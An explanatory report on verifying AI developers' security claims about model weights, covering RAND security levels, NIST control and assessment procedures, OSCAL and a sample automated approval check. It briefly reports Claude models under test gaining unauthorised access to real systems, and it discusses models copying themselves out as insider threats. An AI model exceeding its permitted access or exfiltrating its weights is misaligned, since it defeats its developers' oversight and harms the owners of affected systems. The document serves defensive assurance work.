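# Verifying AI Developers' Security Claims: Controls, Assessment Procedures and Automated Checks

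## What AI developers claim about their security and why outsiders cannot easily check it

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots and coding agents is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer learns during training. Anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to produce about 750 words with a finished model. A thief also avoids the developer's filters and monitoring, which run on the developer's servers.

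The companies that train such models therefore publish statements about how they guard them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new security measures at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and reports that 5.2% of the company's employees worked on security or related jobs. Developers also say that they log access to the weights and that they tested a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Customers, insurers and governments rely on these statements, but very few of them can go inside the companies to check.

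### Claims, controls and tests

A pharmacy has all the parts of the problem. Suppose the owner says that no member of staff can walk off with the morphine. That is a security claim, a statement that a protection exists and works. The claim rests on a control, which is a protection that the pharmacy must have in place. Here, the control is that the morphine stays in a cabinet that opens only with two keys, held by different people. The control specifies what must be true but not how to check it. Checking it requires an assessment procedure, a set of written steps. In this case the steps are trying the cabinet door, asking one pharmacist to open it unaided, and comparing the number of ampoules with the register. The results are the evidence, and whoever carries out the steps is the assessor, whether that is the owner, a colleague from another branch or a government inspector.

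Two assessors can both judge an AI developer's security "compliant" even if one tested the controls and the other read the written policies. The same verdict can therefore rest on very different amounts of evidence. Direct checks are also difficult because they may have to cover thousands of machines in several countries, some of them belonging to other companies.

### What the claims would have to mean

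Weight custody covers where the weights are, who can read or move them, and under what conditions. A custody claim is true only if it covers every copy, and there are usually several. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, service to the public, and installation at another organisation that runs the model itself. A thief needs only one forgotten, less secure copy in any of these settings, however well the other copies are protected. Copies also leave the developer's premises. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) infers from the list of regions where customers can use Claude that the weights sit in a large number of Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. The people who can move the weights may include technicians who have no permission to read them but have a key to the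 room.

An access log records who or what read, changed or moved a protected item, and when. Checking that the log includes every such event is much harder than checking that its entries are accurate, because a missing entry leaves nothing to inspect. The log must also be protected from the people whose actions it records, since an administrator who can copy the weights may also be able to delete the entry showing it. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had tamper-proof records of who physically accessed its machines at the cloud companies. He argued that even with such records, Anthropic would have little means of confirming that the machines were where the provider said they were.

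The evaluation pipeline is the software and people that select a model, test it and turn the outputs into reported results. Developers use such tests to judge, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The published result is true only if the company tested the model it later released, under the conditions it described, and reported the bad results with the good. Readers can seldom confirm any of this from public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that this information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation or whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

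A statement about test conditions can be wrong without anyone lying. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because a third party's evaluation environment was misconfigured.

### Secure against whom

A developer's claim that its model weights are secure means little unless the developer says what kind of attacker they are secure against, because defenses that stop a casual attacker may not stop a well-equipped one. RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are based on this idea.

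RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-in. With the experts, they then scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack was for each of five classes of attacker, and each class has a matching security level. They generally assigned a protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could realistically carry out the attack it is meant to stop, then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

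| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Some measures for weights and logs |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | An access log or audit trail |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Logging of all sensitive interactions; monitoring of weight copies across the network |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Central storage of weights; copy-resistant software interfaces; approval by more than one person |
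| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; hardware protection of the logs |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer could therefore truthfully claim to meet SL2 in full while one disgruntled engineer could still steal the weights.

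RAND offered the lists as guidance for security teams and stated that they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so there is no official test for the claim "we are at SL3". The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible.

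Others have since used the scale. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. Anthropic adds that it cannot commit to this alone. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for the top level as additions to a US government catalogue of controls. The attacker it describes has the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND has since published a more general aid, the *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), which suggests controls for a particular AI system based on the user's answers to questions. One commentator's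 newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, estimates that the leading companies are now at roughly SL3.

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is easy to confuse with SL3 but covers a different set of attackers. It includes criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. It excludes states that target the company specifically and "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. RAND's definition of SL3 has no such exception. The ASL-3 commitment therefore does not cover the people best placed to copy the weights, although some of Anthropic's measures do apply to them.

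In November 2025 this exception was debated publicly. Habryka argued that "corporate espionage teams" must include teams at the cloud companies that host Claude. With an executive's backing, he said, such a team could get at the machines and extract the weights. One reply from Anthropic's side was that this scenario was out of scope, because people at partner companies with authorised access are insiders. Habryka answered that almost nobody uses "insider" that way. He estimated that his reading excluded perhaps 50 to 100 people and Anthropic's excluded 2,000 to 3,000, though his opponent doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access. The two also disagreed about whether a cloud company would ever try such a theft. Much of the dispute, however, was about the meaning of "insider", which inspecting a server could not have settled.

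### Hashes, signatures and attestation

People can confirm some facts about a secret file without seeing it. The simplest tool for this is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, and with a modern hash function nobody has a practical way to construct a different file that matches. An auditor who records the hash of a model's weights in March can therefore tell in June whether the company is still using the same weights, provided the auditor trusts whoever computes the second hash. The hash doesn't show how many other copies of the weights exist.

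A digital signature is a value computed from a file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. Anthropic, for example, requires signatures on changes to the code repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure. A signature shows which key signed a change, but it doesn't guarantee that the change was good or that the key's rightful owner signed it.

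Hardware attestation applies the same idea to machines. A chip uses a key stored inside it to sign a statement about which code it is running, so a remote party can check the machine without taking its operator's word. The remote party must still trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the chip. Thiergart and colleagues note that the threat models for commercial AI chips leave out physical attacks.

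### Why publication does not settle the matter

A developer could publish its network diagrams, the list of people with access and the exceptions to each rule. This would let outsiders check much more, but it would also help attackers. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, told Habryka that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in cloud environments as it did everywhere else, and that he could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka remained sceptical "given just your word", but granted that verifiable information can open up more ways to attack.

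Anthropic publishes a roadmap of its safety goals with parts redacted, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. Its scaling policy lists other grounds for redacting its risk reports, including export controls, contracts, trade secrets and personal privacy. These grounds are legitimate, but readers cannot tell whether a redacted passage describes a strong control or reveals that one is missing.

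Outside reviewers can sometimes read the text that a developer redacts. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, saw all the redacted text in a risk report that Anthropic prepared in 2025, and Anthropic asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic's current policy requires full external review only when a report covers models that can automate AI research and has significant redactions, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review. Even a reviewer who sees the complete text is only reading a description of the controls and not testing them.

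A developer's description of its safeguards can be wrong for a long time before outsiders learn of it. Since May 2025, Anthropic had presented its classifiers, which block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon, as a central safeguard. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. No weights were stolen. The public learned of the gap because Anthropic disclosed it in its own risk report, and reading the earlier documents more carefully would not have revealed it.

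Brundage and colleagues conclude that transparency alone cannot create well-founded trust in these companies. Besides the confidentiality problem, they argue that much of the detail requires expertise to interpret, and that self-assessment by companies has a poor record in other industries. They want independent auditors to have deep access to non-public information, and they propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

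### One claim, word by word

A developer might claim, "No person acting alone can copy the weights out of the production cluster", meaning the group of machines that run a model for customers. The nearest published equivalent is Anthropic's description of its two-party control. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic claims only that this makes it "less likely" that the takeover of one account exposes the weights. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do, and an exception might let one person act alone.

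Nearly every word in the sentence must be defined before anyone can test the claim. "Person" might mean only employees, or it might include contractors and the cloud company's technicians. It may also need to include software, since Anthropic plans to monitor its AI systems as insiders alongside its staff, and Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider threat. It is unclear whether an engineer is "acting alone" when they control two accounts, or when a tired colleague approves every request. "Copy" could mean one large transfer or a small piece every day for months. The sentence about the production cluster could also be true while the model remains unprotected, if the same weights sit on a research machine that a single engineer can reach.

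A claim about who "can" take the weights is also hard to check from access logs. If the logs are complete, a year without a recorded theft is evidence that nobody took the weights, but much weaker evidence that nobody could have. To check that, an assessor has to examine how the permissions are set up or try to take the weights using one person's credentials.

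## How a control is separated from the procedure that tests it

Before anyone can test the claim that no person acting alone can copy the weights, someone has to turn it into questions an assessor can answer. Security assessors outside AI have had a format for this for more than a decade, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST publishes its controls in one document and the procedures for testing them in another.

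### Two documents for one control

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, is a catalogue of controls. Its entry on dual authorisation requires an organisation to have two people approve certain commands or actions, with a blank where the organisation specifies which ones. The entry contains no instructions on which records an assessor should read, whom to question or what to test.

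Those instructions are in a companion document, SP 800-53A. NIST (2022) published its current revision sixteen months after the catalogue. According to an earlier revision, since withdrawn, NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (2014), an organisation uses the catalogue to choose its controls and the companion to assess and monitor them. The assessor has to establish whether the organisation implemented a control correctly, whether the control operates as intended and whether it produces the desired outcome. The answers can differ, since a developer might install a two-person approval system exactly as designed and keep it running, but still lose the weights through a research machine that the system doesn't cover.

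### What an assessment procedure contains

*Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts the procedures for organisations outside the government that hold sensitive government information. For example, it covers a requirement that only certain people have privileged accounts, which give administrators special powers, and that these people use an ordinary account for ordinary work.

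The procedure opens with an assessment objective, which consists of the words "Determine if" and a list of determination statements. Here there are three:

- The organisation has defined the people or roles that may have privileged accounts.
- Only those people or roles have them.
- The organisation requires them to use ordinary accounts for anything unrelated to security.

The opening statement is there because the requirement contains a blank, which NIST calls an organisation-defined parameter. Wherever a control has a blank, the assessor first checks that the organisation has filled it in. The procedure for managing accounts starts with six such checks, including whether the organisation has specified how long an account may go unused before being disabled. Each statement has its own identifier, which links a finding to the exact part of the control it concerns.

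The procedure lists three methods below the statements. An assessor can examine something, such as a policy or a list of accounts, by reading, inspecting or analysing it. They can interview the people involved. They can also test a mechanism or activity by running it under set conditions and comparing the result with what should happen. For each method, the procedure lists objects to choose from. To assess privileged accounts, an assessor could examine the system's own list of them, interview the administrators and test the mechanism that limits what each account can do. The choice affects how strong the evidence for a finding is, because a test shows what the system did at least once and a policy shows only what the organisation intends.

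For each statement, the assessor records "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The second finding also covers cases in which the assessor could not get enough information to decide. If an AI developer kept its weights in a cloud provider's data centre and the provider refused to let the assessor in, the developer could not count any statement left undecided as satisfied.

Two attributes describe how thorough an assessment is. Depth is the rigour of the examination, interview or test, and coverage is the range of things the assessor applies it to. Each can be basic, focused or comprehensive. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* explains that at basic depth, an assessor reviews a document for the required content and obvious errors. At comprehensive depth, the assessor analyses it thoroughly enough to have strong grounds for thinking it correct, complete and consistent. Basic coverage means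 a representative sample. Focused coverage adds specific items that matter for the objective, which in a cluster of AI servers might be the backup system and the machine administrators use in emergencies. Comprehensive coverage requires an even larger sample.

NIST once supported more detailed procedures called "assessment cases", written by a working group led by the US Department of Justice. They broke each determination into numbered actions and specified a method, the objects, the depth and coverage, and the information to obtain for each action. They also listed which other controls an assessor should look at before, at the same time and afterwards. The group has disbanded, and NIST will not write cases for the 2014 revision of SP 800-53A or any later one, although assessors may still use the old cases as models. The current procedures therefore go no further than listing things an assessor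 might look at.

### The example claim in five statements

Dual authorisation is the control in SP 800-53 closest to the example claim, "No person acting alone can copy the weights out of the production cluster." Under NIST's pattern it would produce only two statements: that the organisation has defined the actions that need two people, and that the system enforces the rule for those actions. The claim needs more than that, because second accounts, exceptions and powerful administrators could all make it false. One possible split is this:

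| Determination statement | Method | Object | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer has listed the machines in the cluster, the people and software whose access counts, and the actions that count as copying. | Examine | Security plan, machine inventory and account lists, including the cloud provider's | The assessor finds a machine that holds the weights, or an account that can reach them, missing from the lists |
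| 2. The system blocks every listed action until a second person approves it. | Test | The approval mechanism, using a harmless file stored under the same rules as the weights | A tester with one engineer's credentials completes a listed action unaided |
| 3. The requester and the approver are always different people. | Examine and test | Account records, a sample of past approvals, and the approval mechanism | One person stands behind both accounts in a past approval, or the mechanism accepts an approval from the requester's second account |
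| 4. No exception or emergency route lets one person skip the approval. | Examine and interview | The register of exceptions, and the engineers who handle emergencies | The register contains such an exception, or an engineer describes a route that is missing from it |
| 5. No administrator can remove the approval rule alone. | Test | A copy of the access system with the same configuration | One administrator switches the rule off, or exempts an account from it, without a second person |

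The other statements depend on the list of actions in statement 1. If that list omits pulling a disk from a server, or sending out a small piece of the file every day, the developer can satisfy the remaining statements without blocking those routes. In statement 1, the developer must also say whether a cloud company's technician counts as a person. Statement 4 includes interviews because a register contains only the exceptions that somebody recorded.

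Splitting the control into statements makes a bad result more useful, because the developer's engineers and customers can see what needs fixing. A developer that fails only statement 5, for example, has a working approval system that one administrator can turn off. The split also lets the developer check different parts at different intervals, which was one of NIST's reasons for breaking controls into smaller statements in 2014. The developer could repeat the test in statement 2 after every software update and hold the interviews twice a year.

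The assessor still has to choose the depth and coverage of the tests. For statement 2, an assessor could try one ordinary download from one server, or every listed action on every type of machine, and write "satisfied" in both cases. The five statements also don't cover every weakness. A colleague who approves every request without reading it still counts as a second person, so the developer passes. An assessor could check how often approvers refuse requests and how quickly they answer, but the claim doesn't specify how quick an approval must be before it no longer counts.

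### Which AI documents have both halves

Three sets of documents now apply this approach to AI systems, and only one of them comes with its own tests.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5, the top level on RAND's scale, is an overlay, a set of additions and changes to SP 800-53. Each entry reproduces NIST's control and discussion, then adds guidance for SL5 and sometimes fills in the control's blanks. Version 0.1, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as building secure facilities and getting security features designed into chips. Its table of contents lists no assessment procedures, and its format for control entries has no place for them.

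An assessor could start from the procedures in SP 800-53A, which were written for the original controls, because the overlay keeps NIST's wording. But those procedures do not cover what the overlay adds. For dual authorisation, the SL5 guidance adds that at least one of the people approving an operation on weights must hold the highest of five internal clearance levels. NIST's control text does not mention such clearances, so the assessor would have to write that determination statement. The existing procedures cover even less of the rules on constructing facilities, which have no direct equivalent in SP 800-53. The drafters based those rules on US government standards for rooms that hold classified intelligence.

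Some passages in the draft are nearly tests already. An organisation must assess a sample of AI chips before accepting them, checking that the host computer cannot read the chip's isolated memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Equipment racks that process the protected models need shielding that weakens electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, which a technician can measure.

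NIST's own AI overlays are much less developed. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST plans to cover five use cases, including one on security controls for AI developers. So far, the project's page has a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will break down or screens job applicants.

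In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to release drafts of the first two volumes by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. The developer volume is fourth, and *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes mapping SP 800-53 to two existing guides for it, one on secure software development for AI models and one on managing their misuse. NIST also assumes that an organisation has implemented its controls for "moderate" impact systems, though it says it will revisit this assumption. The SL5 drafters intend to build on far stricter baselines.

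The outline's template for an overlay entry has room for parameter values, changes to the control and changes to the discussion, but not for assessment procedures. The outline's summary table gives eleven example controls, and almost all the proposed changes are to the discussion. One control gets a recommended parameter value, and none gets a new requirement. The procedures in SP 800-53A would therefore still fit these controls. But assessors derive determination statements from the text of the control, so an organisation could ignore the new AI-specific advice in the discussion and still receive "satisfied" on every statement.

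The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, has published both a set of controls and a procedure for assessing them. Its *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, including 13 in a model security domain that covers protection of the weights. A developer can complete a 320-question self-assessment and submit it to a public registry, or go on to certification by an outside auditor.

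The Cloud Security Alliance publishes separate guidelines for developers and auditors on the same control text. For example, one control requires independent assessments at least once a year. *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) advises the developer to hire assessors who know AI and are independent of the teams that build and run the system. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells the auditor to obtain the resulting reports, confirm that the assessments covered the training environment, and check whether the developer fixed earlier findings.

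The auditing steps vary a lot in quality. A good step for secure software development has the auditor obtain a complete inventory of the models developed in the period, check it against the logs of training jobs, and only then draw a sample. This makes it harder for a developer to keep a problematic model out of the audit. The steps for protecting audit logs are looser. One has the auditor verify that certain logs are kept, "where feasible", in storage that nobody can overwrite. A later one, without that qualification, has the auditor look for either such storage or cryptographic integrity checks on critical logs. The auditor interviews staff, inspects records and checks that internal audits test the protection, but no step has the auditor try to alter a log.

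One control covers removing sensitive data from logs, but a company's policy may forbid outsiders to read the logs. Under the guideline, that "policy should be cited, and this step skipped", although the auditor may be able to use logs from a test environment instead. Under NIST's rule, an assessor who could not get enough information to decide would have to record "other than satisfied". The Alliance's documents separate the control from the test, but auditors have to decide for themselves what counts as failing many of the steps. The introduction to the auditing guidelines tells them to use professional judgment and adapt the procedures.

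### What the separation is good for

Any assessor can use a procedure that is not tied to a particular one. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), the draft of the current revision, provides the same procedures for self-assessment and independent assessment. Procedures can also be reused in other countries. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Assessing security requirements for specified information (ITSP.10.171-01)* adapts procedures by Ross and Pillitteri to Canadian law and policy, with no substantial technical changes.

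Reusing test results can also justify more thorough testing. Ross and Pillitteri point out that testing organisations can examine a commercial product in greater depth when customers install it in hundreds of thousands of systems. AI developers buy chips from a few manufacturers, so one demanding test of a chip's attestation feature could serve several developers. Each would still have to show that it had switched the feature on.

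Comparable results are harder to get because NIST wants assessments to be consistent, comparable and repeatable but also wants organisations to be free to adapt them. Ross and Pillitteri state that there is no expected number of methods or objects, and that organisations can choose whatever is sufficient to support their claims. One assessor can therefore read the access policy while another tries to break the rule, and both will have followed the procedure. A reader can compare their findings only if each report states, for every determination statement, which method the assessor used and at what depth and coverage. The discontinued assessment cases, written partly to improve consistency, would have narrowed the difference between assessors.

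Controls and tests also change at different rates. The rule that two people must approve a copy of the weights could stay the same for many years, while its test changes whenever the developer replaces its access software. NIST now updates both documents in small releases. For the first, in 2023, it let organisations already using the catalogue put off the changes until the next major version. Another release, in August 2025, added three controls or enhancements to the catalogue.

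Keeping controls and test procedures in separate documents means the two can become inconsistent. The first edition of SP 800-53A did not appear until the control catalogue had reached its second revision, so the revision numbers did not match, and users were unsure which procedures belonged to which controls. In 2014 NIST skipped two revision numbers to make them match. An AI overlay adds a third document to keep consistent with the others, and a separate set of tests for the overlay would add a fourth.

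Small statements with fixed identifiers are also easy for software to process. NIST restructured the current revision partly to support automated tools, and publishes the procedures in machine-readable formats.

The separation also helps AI developers that want to keep details of their security secret. A company that will not publish its network diagrams could still publish the controls it claims to meet, the determination statements and the finding on each statement, and show the underlying evidence only to the assessor. Outsiders would then know what the assessor had checked without learning how the defences are laid out. A list of unsatisfied statements would still help an attacker, so the developer would probably want to fix the weaknesses before publishing.

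### Vague controls

Separating a control from its test does not help if the control has no definite meaning. One entry in the AI Controls Matrix reads, in full, "Generate audit records containing relevant security information." It does not define "relevant". The Cloud Security Alliance gives auditors sixteen things to inspect for this control, including whether each record shows the type of event, the time, the actor and the source. These details are sensible, but they are in the audit procedure rather than the control. In effect the procedure has become the control, and another organisation could write a procedure for the same sentence with different requirements.

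Developers' own published commitments have been even vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks for managing catastrophic risks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It includes a score, quotations and reasoning for each company on each criterion. The median total was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

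These totals cover more than security, since many of the criteria concern matters such as governance and identifying risks. The scoring also involved judgment, and it assessed the companies' documents rather than their conduct. At least one company, Anthropic, has since issued a new version of its policy. The most relevant finding here is that most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pausing development. Stelling and colleagues concluded that such wording makes it difficult to determine whether a company has kept its commitments.

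Writing the test exposes vague wording in a control early. Anyone who tries to write a determination statement for "we will pause development as appropriate" finds that no observation would count as failure, since the company can always answer that a pause was not appropriate. The control's owner can then rewrite it before an assessor spends weeks on it. This works only if the test writers can send a control back, which an outside auditor working from a company's published framework usually can't do. Companies still have room to improve, since one that adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%, almost three times the median.

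### Who fills in the blanks

A developer that chooses its own parameters can make a strict control easy to pass. Suppose it requires two people only for deleting the weights. The assessor records "satisfied" twice, once because the developer has defined the actions and once because the system enforces the rule for them, even though any engineer can still copy the weights. The opening statement in each NIST procedure only requires the assessor to confirm that a parameter has been defined, without judging whether it is sensible.

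NIST leaves the blanks because a hospital and a weapons laboratory face different risks and need different values. An overlay is supposed to fill them in for one kind of system, and Thiergart and colleagues fill in some of them. For example, they require organisations to repeat background checks at least every 18 months for staff at the lowest sensitivity level and every 13 months for those at the highest. They leave the blank open for dual authorisation, the control closest to the example claim. They advise organisations to decide which actions need two people, with emphasis on operations involving the protected models or the keys to them. An assessor could argue from that guidance that a list that omits copying the models is inadequate, but the developer could reply that the control lets it choose.

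The separation at least turns the choice into a numbered item that people can find and dispute. In the argument over Anthropic's definition of an insider, the two sides had to work out from a few lines of policy who the definition excluded. If the company had published a parameter listing which staff at which partners counted as insiders, they could have argued directly about whether the list was acceptable. A customer or regulator could also set the value instead of the company. Ross and Pillitteri already let customers set the depth and coverage of an assessment, and the same arrangement would work for the parameters in the controls.

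### Building to the test

If developers know the tests in advance, they can prepare for them and neglect everything else. The assessment step in NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* gives them plenty of notice, because assessors follow a plan that has already been reviewed and approved. A developer that knows the assessor will try to download the weights from a production server can secure that server and put off securing the backup system.

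How much harm this does depends on the test. If the test requires that someone with one person's credentials try every action on the list and fail each time, a developer that builds its system to pass has built roughly what the claim describes. If a step only asks the assessor to "confirm that a policy exists", the developer can pass by writing a policy. The safety frameworks have the same weakness, since a company could raise its score under Stelling and colleagues' criteria by rewriting a document without changing its servers. NIST says that assessments are not about checklists, simple pass/fail results or paperwork. The surest way to follow that principle is to use the test method wherever a system can be operated, and to examine documents mainly to find out what to test.

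Assessors can also publish the determination statements but keep the sample secret, much as schools publish a syllabus but not the exam questions. NIST's lists of possible objects suit this approach because the developer doesn't know which ones the assessor will pick. However, two assessors who pick different machines may reach different findings about the same company, so this protection makes assessments somewhat less comparable. A larger sample would reduce the difference but make the assessment longer and more expensive.

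### Controls defined by an attacker

The hardest objection concerns claims that name an attacker, because no assessor can stage the kind of state operation that an SL5 system is supposed to withstand. Testers can disprove such a claim by breaking in, but if they fail after three weeks, they have shown only that the system withstood that team for that long.

Some of the draft's individual requirements have the same problem. Organisations must screen outside data for content designed to corrupt or manipulate AI models, and the detection systems must resist attempts to evade them. An assessor could check that an organisation screens the data and holds it in a separate area until it passes. But Thiergart and colleagues concede in the same passage that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so by their account no organisation could currently satisfy a statement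 that the screening resists a state's best efforts.

The usual reply is to divide the claim again. NIST's procedures can test whether particular controls are in place and work. Showing that those controls together would stop a particular attacker requires an argument, which engineers call an assurance case. Ross and Pillitteri define an assurance case as a body of evidence organised into an argument that some claim about a system is true. In their own procedures, the claim is only that an organisation complies with a list of requirements, which is much easier to show than its ability to defeat a foreign intelligence service.

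For SL5, the argument would have to explain why these controls are enough, and parts of it are missing. The drafters list as open questions whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance network links against the most capable states. Testing more servers would not answer either question. Even if an assessor could one day report that a developer satisfies every determination statement drawn from the SL5 controls, it would still take expert judgment to conclude that the developer is secure against the most capable states, and the experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the top of the scale.

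## How an automated check works

Access settings at an AI developer can change many times a day, while an outside assessor may visit once a year. Software can repeat the same test every hour on every machine it can reach. Takamura and Licata (2025) describe IR 8011, NIST's method for designing such tests, in *Testable Controls and Security Capabilities for Continuous Monitoring*. They consider it impractical for most organisations to monitor all their controls by hand as often as needed.

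An automated check is software that collects evidence about a system, compares it with a stated rule and records the result. The controls, the system description and the results must all be in a form that a program can read. NIST's format for them is the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL).

### OSCAL, document by document

Many organisations keep their security plans in Word documents and spreadsheets. OSCAL replaces these with structured files in which every fact has a labelled field. NIST's *Layers and Models* describes how the files build on one another, starting from the catalogue. The last column of the table below shows what each file might contain for the example claim that nobody acting alone can copy the weights.

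| Document | Contents | Entry for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | Controls, with their blanks, assessment objectives and methods | Dual authorisation, with a blank for the actions that need two people |
| Profile | The controls selected for one kind of system, with any changes and filled-in blanks | "Reading model weights" in the blank |
| Component definition | The controls that a product, policy or process supports | How the storage software enforces a second approval |
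| System security plan | The system's boundary and inventory, and how it meets each control | The production cluster, its storage locations and the approval setting on each |
| Assessment plan | The controls and machines in scope, the methods, the tools and the schedule | An hourly check of the approval setting at every listed location |
| Assessment results | A log of the assessor's actions, the evidence and the findings | One location that allows a read after a single approval |
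| Plan of action and milestones | Open faults and progress in fixing them | The engineer responsible and the date for the repair |

In OSCAL, Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5 would be a profile, because it selects and extends controls from NIST's catalogue. The maker of a storage product can write a component definition once, and each AI developer that uses the product can copy the details into its own security plan. OSCAL can also be used with controls from outside NIST. *Continuous Proactive Security with OSCAL* (Iorga, 2025) presents it as suitable for any domain, including health care and finance, so a catalogue written for AI developers would also fit.

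Each file points to the one it builds on, so a customer can trace a finding back through the assessment plan, the security plan and the profile to the original wording of the control. According to NIST's *Open Security Controls Assessment Language*, software can also detect a change in any of these files and start a new assessment.

The links can also carry errors from one document to another. In NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layer*, an assessment plan must refer to a system security plan, and it normally takes its description of the system from there. The assessor can add items that the security plan lacks, but only if they know about them. If the developer forgot to list a backup server, the assessor's plan will probably omit it too.

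The results file keeps evidence separate from the conclusions drawn from it. According to NIST, it has fields for false alarms, accepted risks and the date the results expire. If a developer tests every hour, NIST recommends a separate block of results for each hour. NIST says the list of open faults is for both customers and the organisation's own staff.

OSCAL doesn't run tests. NIST plans to expand the assessment documents in version 2.0 to support automated assessment, but for now other software has to do the checking. One such tool, Lula, checks the controls in a component definition and writes a results file that marks each one "satisfied" or "not-satisfied", as Lula's *OSCAL* describes. NIST estimates that OSCAL can shorten audits from months to minutes, but that can only be true of the parts that software performs, because interviewing an engineer takes as long as before.

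### One check, step by step

Under IR 8011, the designer of a check first works out what an attacker would do at each stage of an attack and what defence should stop it. The designer then finds the controls that provide this defence, takes their determination statements from SP 800-53A and writes a test. In the 2017 edition, NIST called these tests "defect checks". The method also works with other catalogues, as long as their controls have assessment procedures. The SL5 draft's additions still lack these procedures.

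For the example claim, the determination statement could be "The system prevents anyone from reading the weights until two different people have approved." The engineer who requests access counts as the first person and a colleague as the second.

The designer must first turn this sentence into values that a program can compare, which Takamura and Licata call the desired state specification. In their example, a policy requires accounts to lock after three failed login attempts, so a device set to five fails. For the weights, the rule could require approval from at least two different people at every storage location and allow no exempt accounts.

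A program called a collector then reads the actual settings from the storage system. Another program compares them with the rule and records any difference as a defect. The whole check fits in a few lines:

```
every hour:
    locations = storage locations listed in the security plan
    for each location in locations:
        s = read_access_settings(location)
        if s is missing or out of date:
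            record(location, "other than satisfied", "no current data")
        else if s.approvals_to_read < 2
             or s.same_person_may_approve_twice
             or s.exempt_accounts is not empty:
            record(location, "other than satisfied", s)
        else:
            record(location, "satisfied", s)
```

The branch for missing data follows NIST's rule that an assessor who lacks the information to decide must not record "satisfied". Without this branch, a location whose collector had crashed might drop out of the report or keep its last good result for months.

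An hourly check can still miss a problem. If an administrator removes the second approval at 10:05 and restores it at 10:50, the checks at 10:00 and 11:00 both pass. Takamura and Licata note that a test triggered by the change would be the most timely, though this isn't always feasible. The check above also reads only the settings, which doesn't show whether the system enforces them. To test enforcement, a program would have to attempt a read with one engineer's credentials.

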